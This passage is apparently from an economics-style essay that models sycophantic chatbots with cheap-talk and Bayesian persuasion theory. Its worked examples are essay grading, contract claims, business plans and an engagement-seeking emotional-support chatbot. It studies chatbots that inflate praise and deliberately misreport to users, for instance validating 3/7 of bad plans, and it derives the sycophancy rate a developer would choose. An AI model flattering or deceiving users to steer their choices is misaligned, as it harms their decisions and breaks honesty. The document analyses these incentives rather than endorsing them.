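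A larger vocabulary doesn't help. Suppose the chatbot used "excellent" for essays above 0.65 and "good" for those between 0.3 and 0.65. If the user took these words at their stated meaning, "excellent" would produce an estimate of 0.825 and "good" one of about 0.475. For an essay of 0.6, the chatbot's preferred estimate is 0.7, which is 0.125 away from the estimate for "excellent" and 0.225 away from the one for "good". It would therefore call the essay "excellent", and the user could no longer rely on the stated meanings. The user should treat all the chatbot's compliments as the same grade.

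### Which equilibrium to expect

For every number of grades up to the maximum, there is an equilibrium with exactly that many. At $b = 0.1$ the parties could settle on two grades or on babbling. Both do better on average with two grades, so economists often assume that the most informative equilibrium will prevail. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find that reasoning unconvincing because the chatbot answers after it has seen the essay, and for some essays it prefers babbling. If the quality is 0.4, babbling leaves the user's estimate at 0.5, exactly what the chatbot wants, while two grades would raise it to 0.65.

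"Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria" proposes a different test, called "no incentive to separate". The sender in the lowest state must do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew the state. For an essay of quality 0, our chatbot's ideal estimate is 0.1. If the user knew the quality, her estimate would be 0 and the chatbot's loss would be 0.01. Babbling leads to an estimate of 0.5 and a loss of 0.16, so it fails the test. The two-grade equilibrium leads to an estimate of 0.15 and a loss of 0.0025, so it passes.

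In the uniform example, an equilibrium fails this test whenever its lowest interval is longer than $4b$. In that case there is room for one more grade at the bottom, so a more informative equilibrium exists. Only the equilibrium with the most grades passes. Chen and colleagues prove that this also holds outside the uniform example, under a regularity condition that covers many applications.

One of their arguments for expecting the test to hold in practice suits chatbots rather well. If the sender can prove that the state is no higher than it really is, this removes every equilibrium that fails the test and adds no new ones. A chatbot can often do something like this by quoting a contradiction in the essay or a reference that doesn't exist, which the user can check. Proof in the other direction would have a much larger effect, but it is harder to give, because proving that an essay has no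 flaws is harder than pointing to one. If the chatbot could prove that an essay was at least as good as it is, it would do so for the best essays, then for the next best, and so on until nothing was hidden.

Chen and colleagues also consider games in which talk is almost cheap, either because there is a small chance that the sender is always honest and the receiver always credulous, or because lying has a small cost. As that chance or cost shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach one that passes the test, provided that better states never get lower messages. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) argues that when both players must use strategies that are monotonic in this way, repeatedly adjusting to each other's behaviour leads them to a single informative equilibrium. This argument seems relevant to chatbots because training adjusts their answers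 step by step, but it also requires users to adjust how they read those answers.

Economists haven't agreed on a rule for choosing among equilibria. Farrell's earlier criterion, "neologism-proofness", rejects every equilibrium in the uniform example whenever there is more than one. In *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, Zeng (2025) proposes asking whether the senders who prefer one equilibrium would lead the other senders to switch to it by switching first.

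### When the claim is simply right or wrong

The contract claim leaves no room for grades. Suppose the chatbot knows whether the user can cancel without a fee. Let $\lambda$ now be the weight it puts on her acting correctly, and $1-\lambda$ the weight on her acting on her own claim. (In the essay payoff, $\lambda$ was the weight on confirmation, so the letter has changed sides.)

If her claim is right, cancelling satisfies both aims and the chatbot says so. If her claim is wrong, the chatbot gets $1-\lambda$ when she cancels and $\lambda$ when she doesn't. It will tell her she is wrong only if $\lambda \geq 1-\lambda$, that is, if

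$$\lambda \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Below one-half, the chatbot prefers that the user cancel regardless of what the contract says. If "yes" made her more likely to cancel than "no", the chatbot would always say "yes", and she would have no reason to act on the answer. The chatbot therefore goes from fully informative to useless at a single point, whereas in the essay example it becomes less informative gradually as its bias grows.

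Where that point lies depends on the stakes and on the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose avoiding a mistaken cancellation is worth four times as much to the user as making a correct one. The condition becomes $4\lambda \geq 1-\lambda$, so a weight of 0.2 is enough for honesty. Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Return to equal stakes, with an accuracy of 0.8 and a claim that is 60% likely to be right. When the chatbot judges the claim wrong, there is still a 27% chance that it is right, so correcting her does less for her accuracy. Honesty then requires

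$$0.73\lambda \geq 0.27\lambda + (1-\lambda)$$

which means a weight of about 0.69. A chatbot with $\lambda = 0.6$ would correct her if it were certain and agree with her if it were only fairly sure.

The weight on approval may also vary between conversations, perhaps because the company's instructions differ between products or because training rewarded agreement more on some topics than others. Suppose the chatbot knows the truth, and $\lambda$ is below one-half in a share $s$ of conversations. In those it says "yes" whatever the truth is, and in the rest it is honest. This $s$ is the sycophancy rate from the first section, now explained by varying incentives. The user can't tell which kind of conversation she is in. She can trust a "no" completely, because only an honest chatbot would say it, but she has to discount a "yes" by an amount that depends on $s$.

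If $s$ is high enough, the sycophantic conversations can make the honest ones useless as well. If 100 users each think their claim is only 30% likely to be right, and $s = 0.5$, the 30 who are right all hear "yes", and so do 35 of the 70 who are wrong. A "yes" is now more likely to be wrong than right, so none of them should cancel, including the 30 whom an honest chatbot would have helped. A "yes" can affect what these users do only if $s$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. A user who was already 60% sure would have cancelled without any advice, so sycophancy harms her when her claim is wrong and the chatbot doesn't tell her "no".

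When conversations repeat, a sender's concern for its reputation can keep it from revealing everything it knows. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) cites models by Sobel (1985) and Morris (2001) in which this happens when the receiver doesn't know whether the sender's interests match hers. For example, an honest chatbot might withhold a deserved "yes" because a sycophantic one would also say it.

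### A chatbot that wants one reaction whatever the truth

When $\lambda$ is below one-half, the chatbot wants the same action in both states. In the essay example, this corresponds to a chatbot that wants the user's estimate to be as high as possible whatever the essay's quality. It would always send the message that raised her estimate most, so every message it uses must leave her with the same estimate, and its praise tells her nothing useful. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, start from the more general condition that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, all the messages it uses must give it the same payoff.

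A sender that must gain equally from every message it sends can sometimes still reveal information, even about a single quantity. In one of their examples, a broker earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells. The client starts with the holding that is best given what she knows. The broker can credibly tell her whether her ideal holding is above or below the median, because either answer leads to the same amount of trading. Similarly, a chatbot that gained only from how much a user reworked her essay could credibly tell her that it was too long or too short. It would never tell her that the length was right, because it would gain nothing from doing so.

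Comparisons offer a more general way around the problem. Suppose an essay has two qualities, argument and style, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the chatbot wants to maximize the sum of the user's two estimates. If it says "your argument is better than your style", she raises her estimate of the argument from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers her estimate of the style from 1/2 to 1/3. If it says the reverse, the estimates swap. The sum is 1 in either case, so the chatbot has no reason to lie, and her total expected squared error falls by a third. She still can't learn whether the essay is good overall.

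Lipnowski and Ravid credit Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) with showing that a sender can always influence the receiver by trading off dimensions in this way. The sender doesn't have to care about the dimensions equally. If the chatbot cared twice as much about her opinion of the argument as about her opinion of the style, its comparison would have to pair any good news about the argument with twice as much bad news about the style.

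The same reasoning applies when the user chooses among several options. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied a seller with several products who wants to make a sale but doesn't mind which one the buyer takes. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when the products' values are independent and equally distributed, the seller can do no better with cheap talk than to name the best product, and this equilibrium is also the best one for the buyer. If a user has three drafts of an essay and the chatbot names the best, her estimate of that draft rises from 0.5 to 0.75, whichever draft it is. A chatbot that wants her to submit something gains equally from naming any of them, so it can be truthful.

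The problem is harder when the sender gains more from one recommendation than from another. Lipnowski and Ravid illustrate this with a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 if he adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1 and 0 if he adopts neither. He adopts a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good, and at exactly 75% he is indifferent between adopting it and adopting neither.

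If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Communication becomes possible if that recommendation is less reliable. Suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and also a third of the time when it isn't. The lawmaker is then exactly 75% sure after hearing "reform 2", and he follows the advice half the time. The think tank earns an average of 1 from recommending reform 2 and a certain 1 from recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to change this pattern. In general, a sender gains credibility by making its most self-serving message less informative. Similarly, a chatbot that earned more when users chose the premium plan would be credible only if users often ignored its recommendation of that plan.

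This kind of credibility is wasteful. If the think tank made honest recommendations and the lawmaker followed them, the think tank would earn 1.5 on average and the lawmaker would always adopt the right reform. Arieli and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the same kind of waste occurs whenever the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state and its cheap talk affects what the receiver does. Some other outcome would then be better for one of them and no worse for the other.

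All these arrangements require the user to know what the chatbot gains from each answer. If she has mentioned that the second draft is her favourite, and the chatbot gains by agreeing, it has a reason to name that draft even when another is better, so the comparison has the same problem as ordinary praise.

### When exaggeration has a price

The models so far have attached no penalty to anything the sender says. Kartik (2009) observes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that most theories of communication either let the sender lie without penalty or let the sender withhold information but not lie. A chatbot with the aversion to lying described in the previous section falls between these cases.

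Suppose the chatbot gives a numerical mark $m$ and loses $k(m-\omega)^2$ for misstating the quality, on top of its usual loss from the user's estimate. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that neither quality nor marks have an upper or lower limit. There is then an equilibrium in which the chatbot adds a constant $d$ to every mark and the user subtracts it again. Given that she subtracts $d$, the chatbot chooses $m$ to minimise

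$$(m - d - \omega - b)^2 + k(m-\omega)^2$$

The mark $m = \omega + d$ is the best choice only if $d = b/k$. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, the chatbot inflates every mark by 0.2. An essay that deserves 0.4 gets a mark of 0.6, and the user correctly infers that it deserves 0.4.

The chatbot inflates its marks by 0.2, but no information is lost because the user subtracts the 0.2. The chatbot loses $b^2/k$, here 0.02, by exaggerating, yet it can't stop, because the user would subtract 0.2 from an honest mark as well. The user can recover the exact mark here, unlike at the start of this section, because each further exaggeration adds a larger penalty for the chatbot than the last, and at 0.2 the added penalty cancels the gain from going higher.

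A smaller penalty for lying leads to more inflation, but real scales have a top. With $k = 0.1$, the chatbot would need to inflate marks by a full point on a scale that is only one point long. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) summarises Kartik's finding that, on a scale with a top, senders in low states can still give distinct reports, while those in high states bunch together. The user can therefore infer an essay's quality from a mediocre mark but not from a perfect one, which covers a wide range of essays. The cheap-talk model has the same asymmetry between praise and criticism.

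It is less clear how much information survives as the penalty for lying approaches zero. In the uniform example of Chen and colleagues, the monotone equilibria approach the most informative set of grades. Bertomeu finds that a very small penalty can bring communication close to full revelation, even though it drops back to coarse grades when the penalty is exactly zero. The results seem to differ because Chen and colleagues use a scale with a top, which limits exaggeration, while the reports in Bertomeu's result become ever more inflated.

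To decode a message, the user also has to know how much to subtract. In Bertomeu's model, the sender faces a penalty for departing from a standard the receiver never sees, such as an internal score. If a chatbot marks essays against a hidden rubric that suits some essays better than others, the rubric's errors pass into the mark and the user can't remove them. Bertomeu also considers a sender who gives both a verbal label, which carries no penalty, and a number, which does. With a moderate conflict of interest, the combination works better than either alone. With a small conflict, everyone prefers labels alone, because the labels are already fine-grained and adding the number makes them coarser.

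Credulous users can also make exaggeration costly, a case that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani studied in 2007. Suppose lying itself is free, but a share $c$ of users take every mark literally while the rest subtract the usual inflation. The chatbot can't tell them apart. It won't raise its marks without limit, because it wants the literal readers to overestimate by only $b$, and anything more costs it. Balancing the two groups on an unlimited scale gives an inflation of

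$$d = \frac{b}{c}$$

If all users are credulous, the chatbot adds 0.1 to each mark, and they overrate their essays by exactly the amount it prefers. If only a quarter are credulous, it adds 0.4. The informed users subtract this and recover the true mark, while the credulous ones overrate their essays by 0.4, four times the amount the chatbot prefers. The credulous users' error grows as more users learn to discount praise.

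### Threatening to stop listening

A user who returns to the same chatbot might try to keep it honest by threatening to ignore it permanently if she ever catches it flattering her. This threat can support full honesty if she always learns the truth later and the chatbot's payoff depends enough on future conversations.

Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that the receiver would carry out a threat to ignore the chatbot. Doing so would hurt her as well, since they assume she has no other source of information, and both sides would rather forget the offence and start again. Their model therefore allows only punishments that the two sides would never both prefer to abandon once begun. Under this condition, the receiver can't get close to her best outcome, however patient the two sides are.

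The chatbot and the user can sustain a compromise in which the chatbot tells the truth and the user doesn't take full advantage of it. She might learn that her essay is worth 0.40 and still treat it as a 0.43, perhaps by submitting it slightly before she thinks it is ready. This concession partly satisfies the chatbot's bias, and she would withdraw it for a time if she caught the chatbot lying. In this version of the essay game, the best such arrangement for the user gets worse as the bias $b$ grows, but it remains clearly better than babbling even when $b$ is far above 1/4, the level at which a single conversation becomes uninformative.

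## How much information survives when the answering rule is fixed in advance

If a chatbot's maker can fix the marking rule before any essay arrives, and the user knows the rule, the approval bias $b$ no longer reduces the information she gets. The chatbot's expected loss is still the user's expected squared error plus $b^2$. No rule changes the $b^2$ term, so the maker does best by minimizing the user's error, and exact marks reduce it to zero. Even at $b = 0.25$, where cheap talk conveys no information, a committed chatbot tells the user the essay's exact quality.

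Commitment helps the user much less when the chatbot wants the same reaction whatever the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. In a chatbot version, a user asks whether her business plan is good. Her prior that it is good is 0.3, and she will go ahead only if the chatbot's answer raises this probability to at least 0.5. The chatbot can tell good plans from bad ones. It gains 1 if she goes ahead and 0 if she doesn't.

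### Beliefs must average to the prior

Whatever rule the maker chooses, the user's posteriors must average to her prior, so if one message raises her confidence, another must lower it enough to compensate. If her prior is 0.3, an honest chatbot raises her belief to 1 in 30% of cases and lowers it to 0 in the other 70%, which averages to 0.3. A chatbot that praises every plan leaves her belief at 0.3.

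Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only restriction on the user's posteriors is that they average to her prior, so there is a rule that produces any set of posteriors that does. Let $\mu_0(\omega)$ be her prior probability of state $\omega$. Suppose the maker wants the chatbot to send message $m$ with overall probability $\tau_m$, and wants the user to assign probability $\mu_m(\omega)$ to state $\omega$ after seeing it. The chatbot should then send $m$ in state $\omega$ with probability $\mu_m(\omega)\,\tau_m/\mu_0(\omega)$.

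We can therefore solve the maker's problem on a graph. The horizontal axis is the user's belief that the plan is good, and the vertical axis is the chatbot's payoff when she holds that belief. In this example, the payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. A rule with two messages corresponds to two points on the graph. If we join them with a straight line, the line's height at the prior is the chatbot's average payoff.

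The maker's best possible result at each prior is the height of the graph's concave envelope, the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays level. At the prior of 0.3, the envelope is at 0.6 and the graph is at 0, so a well-chosen rule gets 60% of users to go ahead when none would have otherwise.

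Where the string lies on the graph, no rule does better than one that gives the user no information. This is true for the user who is already 60% sure that she can cancel her contract. If the chatbot's maker wants her to cancel, it can't do better than a rule that confirms every claim, which gives her no information.

The maker does best to have the chatbot reveal everything if the graph curves upward everywhere, and nothing if it curves downward everywhere. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist whose ideal policy is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed target. Whatever the target is, he reveals everything if more than half the weight is on the best policy and nothing if less than half is.

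The same algebra applies to a chatbot whose ideal estimate is $(1-\lambda)\omega + \lambda h$, a compromise between the essay's quality $\omega$ and the user's stated opinion $h$. However wrong her opinion is, the chatbot gives exact marks if $\lambda$ is below one-half and no useful information if $\lambda$ is above one-half. Information makes her estimates more accurate but also spreads them more widely around $h$. When $\lambda$ is above one-half, the chatbot loses more from the spread than it gains from the accuracy.

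### Validating three bad plans in seven

For the business plans, the string touches the graph at beliefs of 0 and 0.5, so the maker should aim for these posteriors. They average to 0.3 if 60% of users end up at 0.5 and 40% at 0. The chatbot produces this split by validating every good plan and 3/7 of the bad ones.

Out of 100 plans, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The chatbot validates the 30 good ones and 30 of the bad ones. A user whose plan it validates is therefore exactly 50% sure that her plan is good, and she goes ahead. If the chatbot validated one more bad plan, her posterior would fall to 30/61, or about 49%, and she would ignore the validation. The other 40 users learn that their plans are bad. Their rejections make the validations believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who gains credibility by telling some customers that a car isn't for them.

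A chatbot with perfect judgment and a sycophancy rate $s$ of 3/7 would also answer this way. In the previous section, 3/7 was the limit above which a "yes" could no longer affect users who start at 30%. A maker that wants as many users as possible to go ahead will choose that rate.

The user makes no better decisions with this chatbot than without it. Without it, all 100 users would drop their plans, and 70 would be right. With it, all 40 who drop their plans are right, as are 30 of the 60 who go ahead, so the total is still 70. An honest chatbot would raise it to 100. The user's beliefs do become more accurate, with their expected squared error falling from 0.21 to 0.15. But she can be certain only when the chatbot tells her to drop a plan, which she would have done anyway. When it validates a plan, she is indifferent between going ahead and dropping it.

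She isn't worse off on average either. Arieli and colleagues cite a result by Ichihashi (2019) that persuasion is always efficient when the receiver has only two actions. Here this means that neither the user nor the chatbot could do better without the other doing worse. But the chatbot receives the entire gain compared with silence. Arieli and colleagues show that persuasion can be inefficient when there are more than two actions, as when a user chooses among several risky plans and a safe alternative.

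### The same chatbot without commitment

If this chatbot couldn't commit to an answering rule in advance, it would say "yes" every time, as with the contract claim. The user would learn nothing from the answer, so her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would drop her plan.

Lipnowski and Ravid use a different curve over the same graph, the quasiconcave envelope, to describe the sender's best result without commitment. Since such a sender must gain equally from every message it uses, we can only join points on the graph with horizontal lines. These lines can fill a dip between two higher stretches but can't smooth out a step. The business-plan graph has a step and no dip, so the quasiconcave envelope is the graph itself, and its height at 0.3 is 0. The chatbot's gain from commitment is the gap between the two envelopes, which is 0.6 here.

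The payoff graph for the think tank from the previous section dips where the lawmaker is unsure, because he then adopts neither reform. Without commitment, the think tank earns 1, because he follows only half of its recommendations of reform 2. With commitment, it can make the same recommendations and earn 5/3, because he can follow all of them.

Commitment can also be partial. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who commissions a report and can influence its contents with some probability. Suppose our chatbot departs from its rule in a share $k$ of conversations and validates every plan in them. The maker can compensate with a stricter rule for the other conversations. At $k = 0.2$, the chatbot should validate 2/7 of bad plans in those other conversations, which keeps the overall share of bad plans validated at 3/7. Once $k$ exceeds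 3/7, even rejecting every bad plan in the other conversations can't make up for the departures, and the share of users who go ahead drops abruptly from 60% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues find that such sudden drops can occur, and that giving the sender more influence can sometimes benefit the receiver.

### An emotional-support chatbot that wants engagement

Pahuja and colleagues apply the prosecutor example to emotional-support chatbots such as Replika. A user needs support with probability $p$. Her payoff is $1-x$ if she keeps talking when she needs support, $x$ if she stops when she doesn't, and 0 if she makes either mistake. She therefore keeps talking only if she thinks the probability that she needs support is at least $x$. The higher $x$ is, the more she loses by talking needlessly. The chatbot gets 1 whenever she keeps talking.

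If $p$ is above $x$, she talks anyway and the chatbot has no need to persuade her. If $p$ is below $x$, the best rule for the chatbot is to tell everyone who needs support that they need it, and to tell a user who is fine that she needs support with probability

$$\tau = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}$$

The message then leaves her belief at exactly $x$, and a share $p/x$ of users keep talking. With $p = 0.3$ and $x = 0.5$, the misreporting rate is 3/7 and 60% keep talking, as with the business plans. More sceptical users get more truthful answers. If the threshold rises to 0.75, the misreporting rate falls to 1/7 and only 40% keep talking.

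In the formula Pahuja and colleagues give, the misreporting rate rises with $p$ and approaches 1 as $p$ approaches $x$, because a user who is nearly convinced needs little evidence. This contradicts their conclusion that misrepresentation is most pronounced when $p$ is low relative to $x$, which is where they suggest regulators may be needed most.

Their finding that deception doesn't lower the user's expected payoff is correct if the alternative is a silent chatbot. Under the chatbot's best rule she gets $(1-p)x$, or 0.35 in the example, the same as if she never talked to it. But Pahuja and colleagues treat a truthful chatbot as equivalent to a silent one, and it isn't. A user who heard a truthful "you need support" would keep talking, so her expected payoff would be

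$$p(1-x) + (1-p)x$$

which is 0.5 in the example. Compared with honesty, deception costs her 0.15, nearly a third of what she could have had. It also gains the chatbot less than they report, because a truthful chatbot would already keep 30% of users talking.

Pahuja and colleagues then suppose that the user has her own sense of how she is doing, which is correct with probability $\alpha$. To persuade even the users who feel fine, the chatbot has to multiply its misreporting rate by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the rate falls from 3/7 to 1/7. They put the resulting engagement at 20%, but their rule gives 40%, because the 30% who need support all keep talking and so does a seventh of the other 70%. The user's payoff is 0.45, not the 0.35 they state.

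The rule isn't the chatbot's best one either, since 40% of users would keep talking if it said nothing, just because they feel bad. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works when the receiver has private information, as long as the graph shows the chatbot's payoff averaged over what the receiver might know. The resulting rule sends a strong message to 10% of users, three-quarters of whom need support, and a weak message to the rest, a quarter of whom need it. About 44% then keep talking. The user's payoff is 0.375, the same as if she relied on her own feelings. So self-knowledge limits the chatbot's influence, as Pahuja and colleagues argue, but it still can't make the chatbot useful to her.

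### What the user has to know

Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, considers only receivers who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. The finding that deception is harmless depends on the user doing both and having the right prior and threshold.

Suppose first that she assumes the chatbot is truthful. Under the 3/7 rule this does no harm, because she does what an informed user would do. But the maker chose 3/7 only because informed users would have ignored a less truthful chatbot. If users believe whatever the chatbot tells them, the maker's best rule is to have it tell everyone that they need support.

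An inaccurate prior can hurt even a user who knows the rule. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara study senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. In one of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder, and no experiment can help the politician if they share a prior. In the support example, suppose users think they have a 40% chance of needing support when the true chance is 30%. The chatbot can then misreport to two-thirds of those who are fine, and users who get its message will still calculate a 50% chance that they need support.

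The table shows the results for 100 users with a threshold of 0.5, of whom 30 need support.

| Chatbot's rule | What users believe | Keep talking | Decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | The true prior | 0 | 70 |
| Tells the truth | The true prior and rule | 30 | 100 |
| Misreports to 3/7 of those who are fine | The true prior and rule | 60 | 70 |
| Misreports to 2/3 of those who are fine | The true rule, but a prior of 40% | 77 | 53 |
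| Tells everyone they need support | That the chatbot is truthful | 100 | 30 |

A user can also misjudge her own threshold. Suppose that needless talking harms her three times as much as missing support she needs, perhaps because it replaces time with friends. Her threshold should then be 0.75. If she acts as though it were 0.5, the 3/7 rule lowers her expected payoff from 0.525 to 0.375. But a user whose true threshold is 0.4 gains from a rule that the maker designed for a threshold of 0.5, because "you need support" leaves her surer than she needs to be.

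Kamenica and Gentzkow say that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, this suggests that the receivers' rationality is limited. That seems right for a single decision with a known rule and a correct prior, but only if harm means being worse off than with no message.

### Whether information can hurt a rational user

Free information can't lower a rational user's expected payoff in a one-off decision, because she could always ignore it. If she believes the business plan is good with probability $\mu$, going ahead is right with probability $\mu$ and dropping it is right with probability $1-\mu$. She picks the better option, so the graph of her expected payoff against $\mu$ is the higher of two straight lines, which forms a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Information can move her belief up or down, but her average belief stays at the prior. Because the graph is V-shaped, her average payoff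 across those beliefs is never below her payoff at the prior.

The 3/7 rule moves her belief to either 0 or 0.5, which are both on the left arm of the V. Along a straight line, the average height equals the height at the average belief, so she gains nothing. She benefits from the chatbot only if some answers move her belief above 0.5.

This guarantee applies only to averages. Of every 100 users, 30 go ahead with bad plans and another 30 go ahead with good plans. All 60 would have dropped their plans without the chatbot, and the two effects cancel out.

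The guarantee also assumes that the user decides right after reading the answer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a user who can inquire further after getting advice. She knows how the advice relates to the truth, and the adviser has no bias. The paper distinguishes gross utility, the expected payoff from her final action, from net utility, which also subtracts the cost of her inquiry. It assumes that an inquiry costs more the more it reduces her uncertainty.

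In their main example, a decision maker, say a doctor, chooses whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 10% chance of having a severe condition, where treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance of having a mild one, where it is worth 1. The remaining 60% is the chance of a condition that treatment makes worse, where it is worth −3. Without advice, the doctor benefits from investigating, and she treats 86% of severe cases, 44% of mild cases and 1% of the cases that treatment makes worse.

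Now an AI system tells her, without error, whether the case is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, the odds are two to one that treatment would do harm, and investigating would gain her a payoff of at most 1, so she neither investigates nor treats, and every mild case goes untreated.

| | Gross utility | Cost of inquiry | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
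| With advice | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Gross utility falls by 17.6%, while net utility more than doubles. Whether the advice did harm depends on who bears the effort of the inquiry. The effort the doctor saves outweighs the loss from worse decisions, but the patients bear that loss and don't share in the savings. A user who asks about her own essay saves the time and also bears the consequences, so net utility is the better measure for her.

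Net utility can fall too. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that advice never lowers net utility under the standard entropy measure of uncertainty, but they give an example with a quadratic measure in which gross utility falls by 22.5% and net utility by 21.1%. The argument that she could ignore the advice doesn't apply here, because the amount their model deducts from her utility for an inquiry depends on what she already believes. The advice has increased the deduction for the inquiry she would otherwise have carried out, and she can't return to her earlier belief to avoid the increase.

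More informative advice can make the final action worse. Chen, Lin and Huang show that whenever some advice lowers gross utility, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which gross utility first falls and then rises. Partial advice can discourage inquiry without being good enough to replace it. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower gross utility.

When there are only two possible states, they prove that advice never lowers gross utility, but the proof depends on their assumption about costs. The contract claim has two states, since it is either right or wrong. Suppose the user's only option is to have a lawyer read the contract, which settles the question and costs 0.2, where a correct decision is worth 1. She is 60% sure of her claim. Without a chatbot, she consults the lawyer, always decides correctly and has a net utility of 0.8. If an impartial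 chatbot with an accuracy of 0.8 says "yes", she becomes 86% sure, and the lawyer is no longer worth the fee. If it says "no", she is 27% sure and still consults the lawyer. She now decides correctly 92% of the time, so her gross utility falls from 1 to 0.92, but her net utility rises to 0.83.

If the chatbot agrees with everyone but she believes it is impartial, she never consults the lawyer. She cancels every time and is right 60% of the time, so her gross and net utility are both 0.6. A user who knew that it always agreed would have remained 60% confident that cancelling was right, paid the lawyer, and had a net utility of 0.8.

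## How far to discount a single agreement

Users rarely know a chatbot's answering rule as exactly as those in the last section did, and may have only a rough idea of its sycophancy rate $s$. How much a single "yes" should change a user's belief depends on $s$, the chatbot's accuracy $q$ and her prior.

Chandra and colleagues simulate a sycophantic chatbot that passes on pieces of evidence. The formulas below come from a simpler model of our own, in which the chatbot only tells the user whether her claim is right.

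### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

Suppose the claim is right. With probability $s$ the chatbot agrees whatever it thinks. With probability $1-s$ it follows its own judgment, which supports the claim with probability $q$. If the claim is wrong, the first probability is the same, but the chatbot's judgment now supports the claim only with probability $1-q$. The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore

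$$\frac{s + (1-s)q}{s + (1-s)(1-q)}$$

The chatbot disagrees only if it is following its own judgment and judges the claim wrong. This has probability $(1-s)(1-q)$ if the claim is right and $(1-s)q$ if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio of disagreement is

$$\frac{(1-s)(1-q)}{(1-s)q} = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The factor $1-s$ cancels. Sycophancy makes disagreement rarer, but it doesn't change what disagreement means when it comes.

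The table applies both formulas to a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.9 and a user who starts at even odds. The last column shows how much one reply reduces her uncertainty on average, in bits, where one bit would settle the question.

| Sycophancy rate $s$ | Chance of agreement | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
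| 0 | 50% | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1/7 | 57% | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even slight sycophancy makes agreement much weaker evidence. At $s = 0.1$ the likelihood ratio falls by almost half, because an impartial chatbot with this accuracy endorses only 10% of wrong claims and sycophancy nearly doubles that rate. At $s = 0.9$, about 96% of the remaining information comes from the 5% of replies that disagree.

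Making the chatbot more accurate does little to make its agreement more informative. If it were never mistaken, the likelihood ratio of its agreement would be $1/s$, so at $s = 0.5$ a "yes" could at most double her odds. Raising $q$ from 0.9 to 1 would move her belief after agreement only from 63% to 67%, while disagreement would go from strong evidence that she is wrong to proof.

The user with the cancellation clause started at 60% confidence, and a "yes" from an impartial chatbot with an accuracy of 0.8 would have raised that to 86%. If that chatbot has a sycophancy rate of 0.5, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise her confidence only to 69%. Its "no" should still lower her confidence to 27%.

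### When agreement stops being worth acting on

Whether the discount matters depends on how sure the user must be before she acts. Let $R$ be the likelihood ratio she needs, which is the odds at which she would act divided by her prior odds. Setting the ratio for agreement equal to $R$ and rearranging, she should act on a "yes" only if

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \leq \frac{q - R(1-q)}{R-1}$$

A user who starts at even odds and acts only if she is at least 80% sure needs $R = 4$. With $q = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 1/6, so the highest sycophancy rate she can tolerate is $s = 1/7$. Above that, a "yes" should still raise her confidence but shouldn't change what she does. A user who needs to be only 60% sure can act on agreement until $s$ reaches 0.6, while one who needs to be 90% sure can't act on it if there is any sycophancy.

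If users knew the rule, a developer who wanted as many of them as possible to act would choose exactly 1/7. The calculation is the same as for the business plans in the previous section, except that this chatbot can make mistakes.

Suppose 700 such users ask, half of whom are right. An impartial chatbot agrees with 350 of them, of whom 315 are right. At $s = 1/7$, the developer's preferred rate, it agrees with 400, of whom 320 are right. The developer gets 50 more users to act, but 45 of them are wrong. A threshold of 80% means that a mistaken action loses four times what a correct one gains, so users gain 315 units and lose 140 with the impartial chatbot. At the developer's preferred rate, they gain 320 and lose 320, which leaves them no better off than if they had never asked.

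### When the sycophancy rate isn't one known number

If the user is unsure of $s$, she can use her average estimate of it, as long as $s$ is independent of whether her claim is right. Both probabilities in the ratio are linear in $s$, so the spread of her estimate doesn't affect how much weight she should give a single answer.

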